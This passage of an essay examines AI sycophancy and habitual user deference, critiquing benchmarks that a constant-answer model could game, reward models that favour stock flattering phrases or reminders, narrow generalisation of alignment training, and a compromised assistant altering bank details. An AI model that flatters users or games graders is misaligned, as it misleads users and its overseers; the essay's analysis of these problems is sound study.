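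If a grading model rewards stock phrases such as "but you know best", an assistant trained against it will learn to say them, and its users will defer as much as before. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits of sycophancy before release, using measures like theirs. But the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 of their Reddit posts, so a model that always said the poster was wrong would get a perfect score. Including posts where the poster had behaved well would fix that problem.

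These tests also measure only what the assistant writes. A more useful measure of habitual deference is how many of the assistant's mistakes its users catch after several months of using it, which a developer can't learn from any set of questions.

### Nagging and condescension

Many people will first object, reasonably, that such an assistant would be a nuisance. If Graham asks 30 questions a day and each answer ends with a reminder that takes ten seconds to read, he will spend about 30 hours a year reading reminders, and he will soon stop taking them in. A developer that rewarded reminders would get a lot of them, because they are the easiest way for a model to look responsible. The insurance answers show that an answer can be checkable without a reminder. A rule against adding length would help keep training from rewarding reminders.

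Condescension is harder to avoid because it depends on who is asking. A retired surveyor who wants to know the excess on an insurance policy doesn't need to be asked to guess it, though someone learning the work might welcome the question. Users can settle much of this by telling the assistant what they want, and an assistant that ignores them will lose some of them to a competitor. Support for independent judgement should also sometimes wait. Sharma and colleagues point out that safety should come first for someone in an acute crisis, and that an assistant focused on empowering them could delay the help they need.

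I think the objection is strong against assistants that withhold answers or moralise, but weak against those that cite a page number instead of boasting about their accuracy.

### Would the training carry over?

An assistant trained on thousands of questions about bills and insurance might learn to give checkable answers on those subjects but not on blood thinners. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, although the test situations were very different from those in training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also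 helped.

That is a reason to teach an assistant why users should be able to check its answers, rather than just train it on an agency benchmark until the score goes up. But Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither source tested deference. A developer could do so fairly cheaply by training an assistant to give easily checked answers about household bills, then measuring how easy its answers are to check on medicines, legal letters and computer code, all of which were left out of the training.

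Even if the training generalised perfectly, it wouldn't protect Graham from a compromised assistant. If he has received answers with page numbers for a year but hasn't looked one up since April, an attacker can keep the page numbers and change the bank details, and he may not notice. A developer could find out how likely users are to miss such a change by occasionally giving wrong page numbers to users who have agreed to the test, and counting how many report the error.
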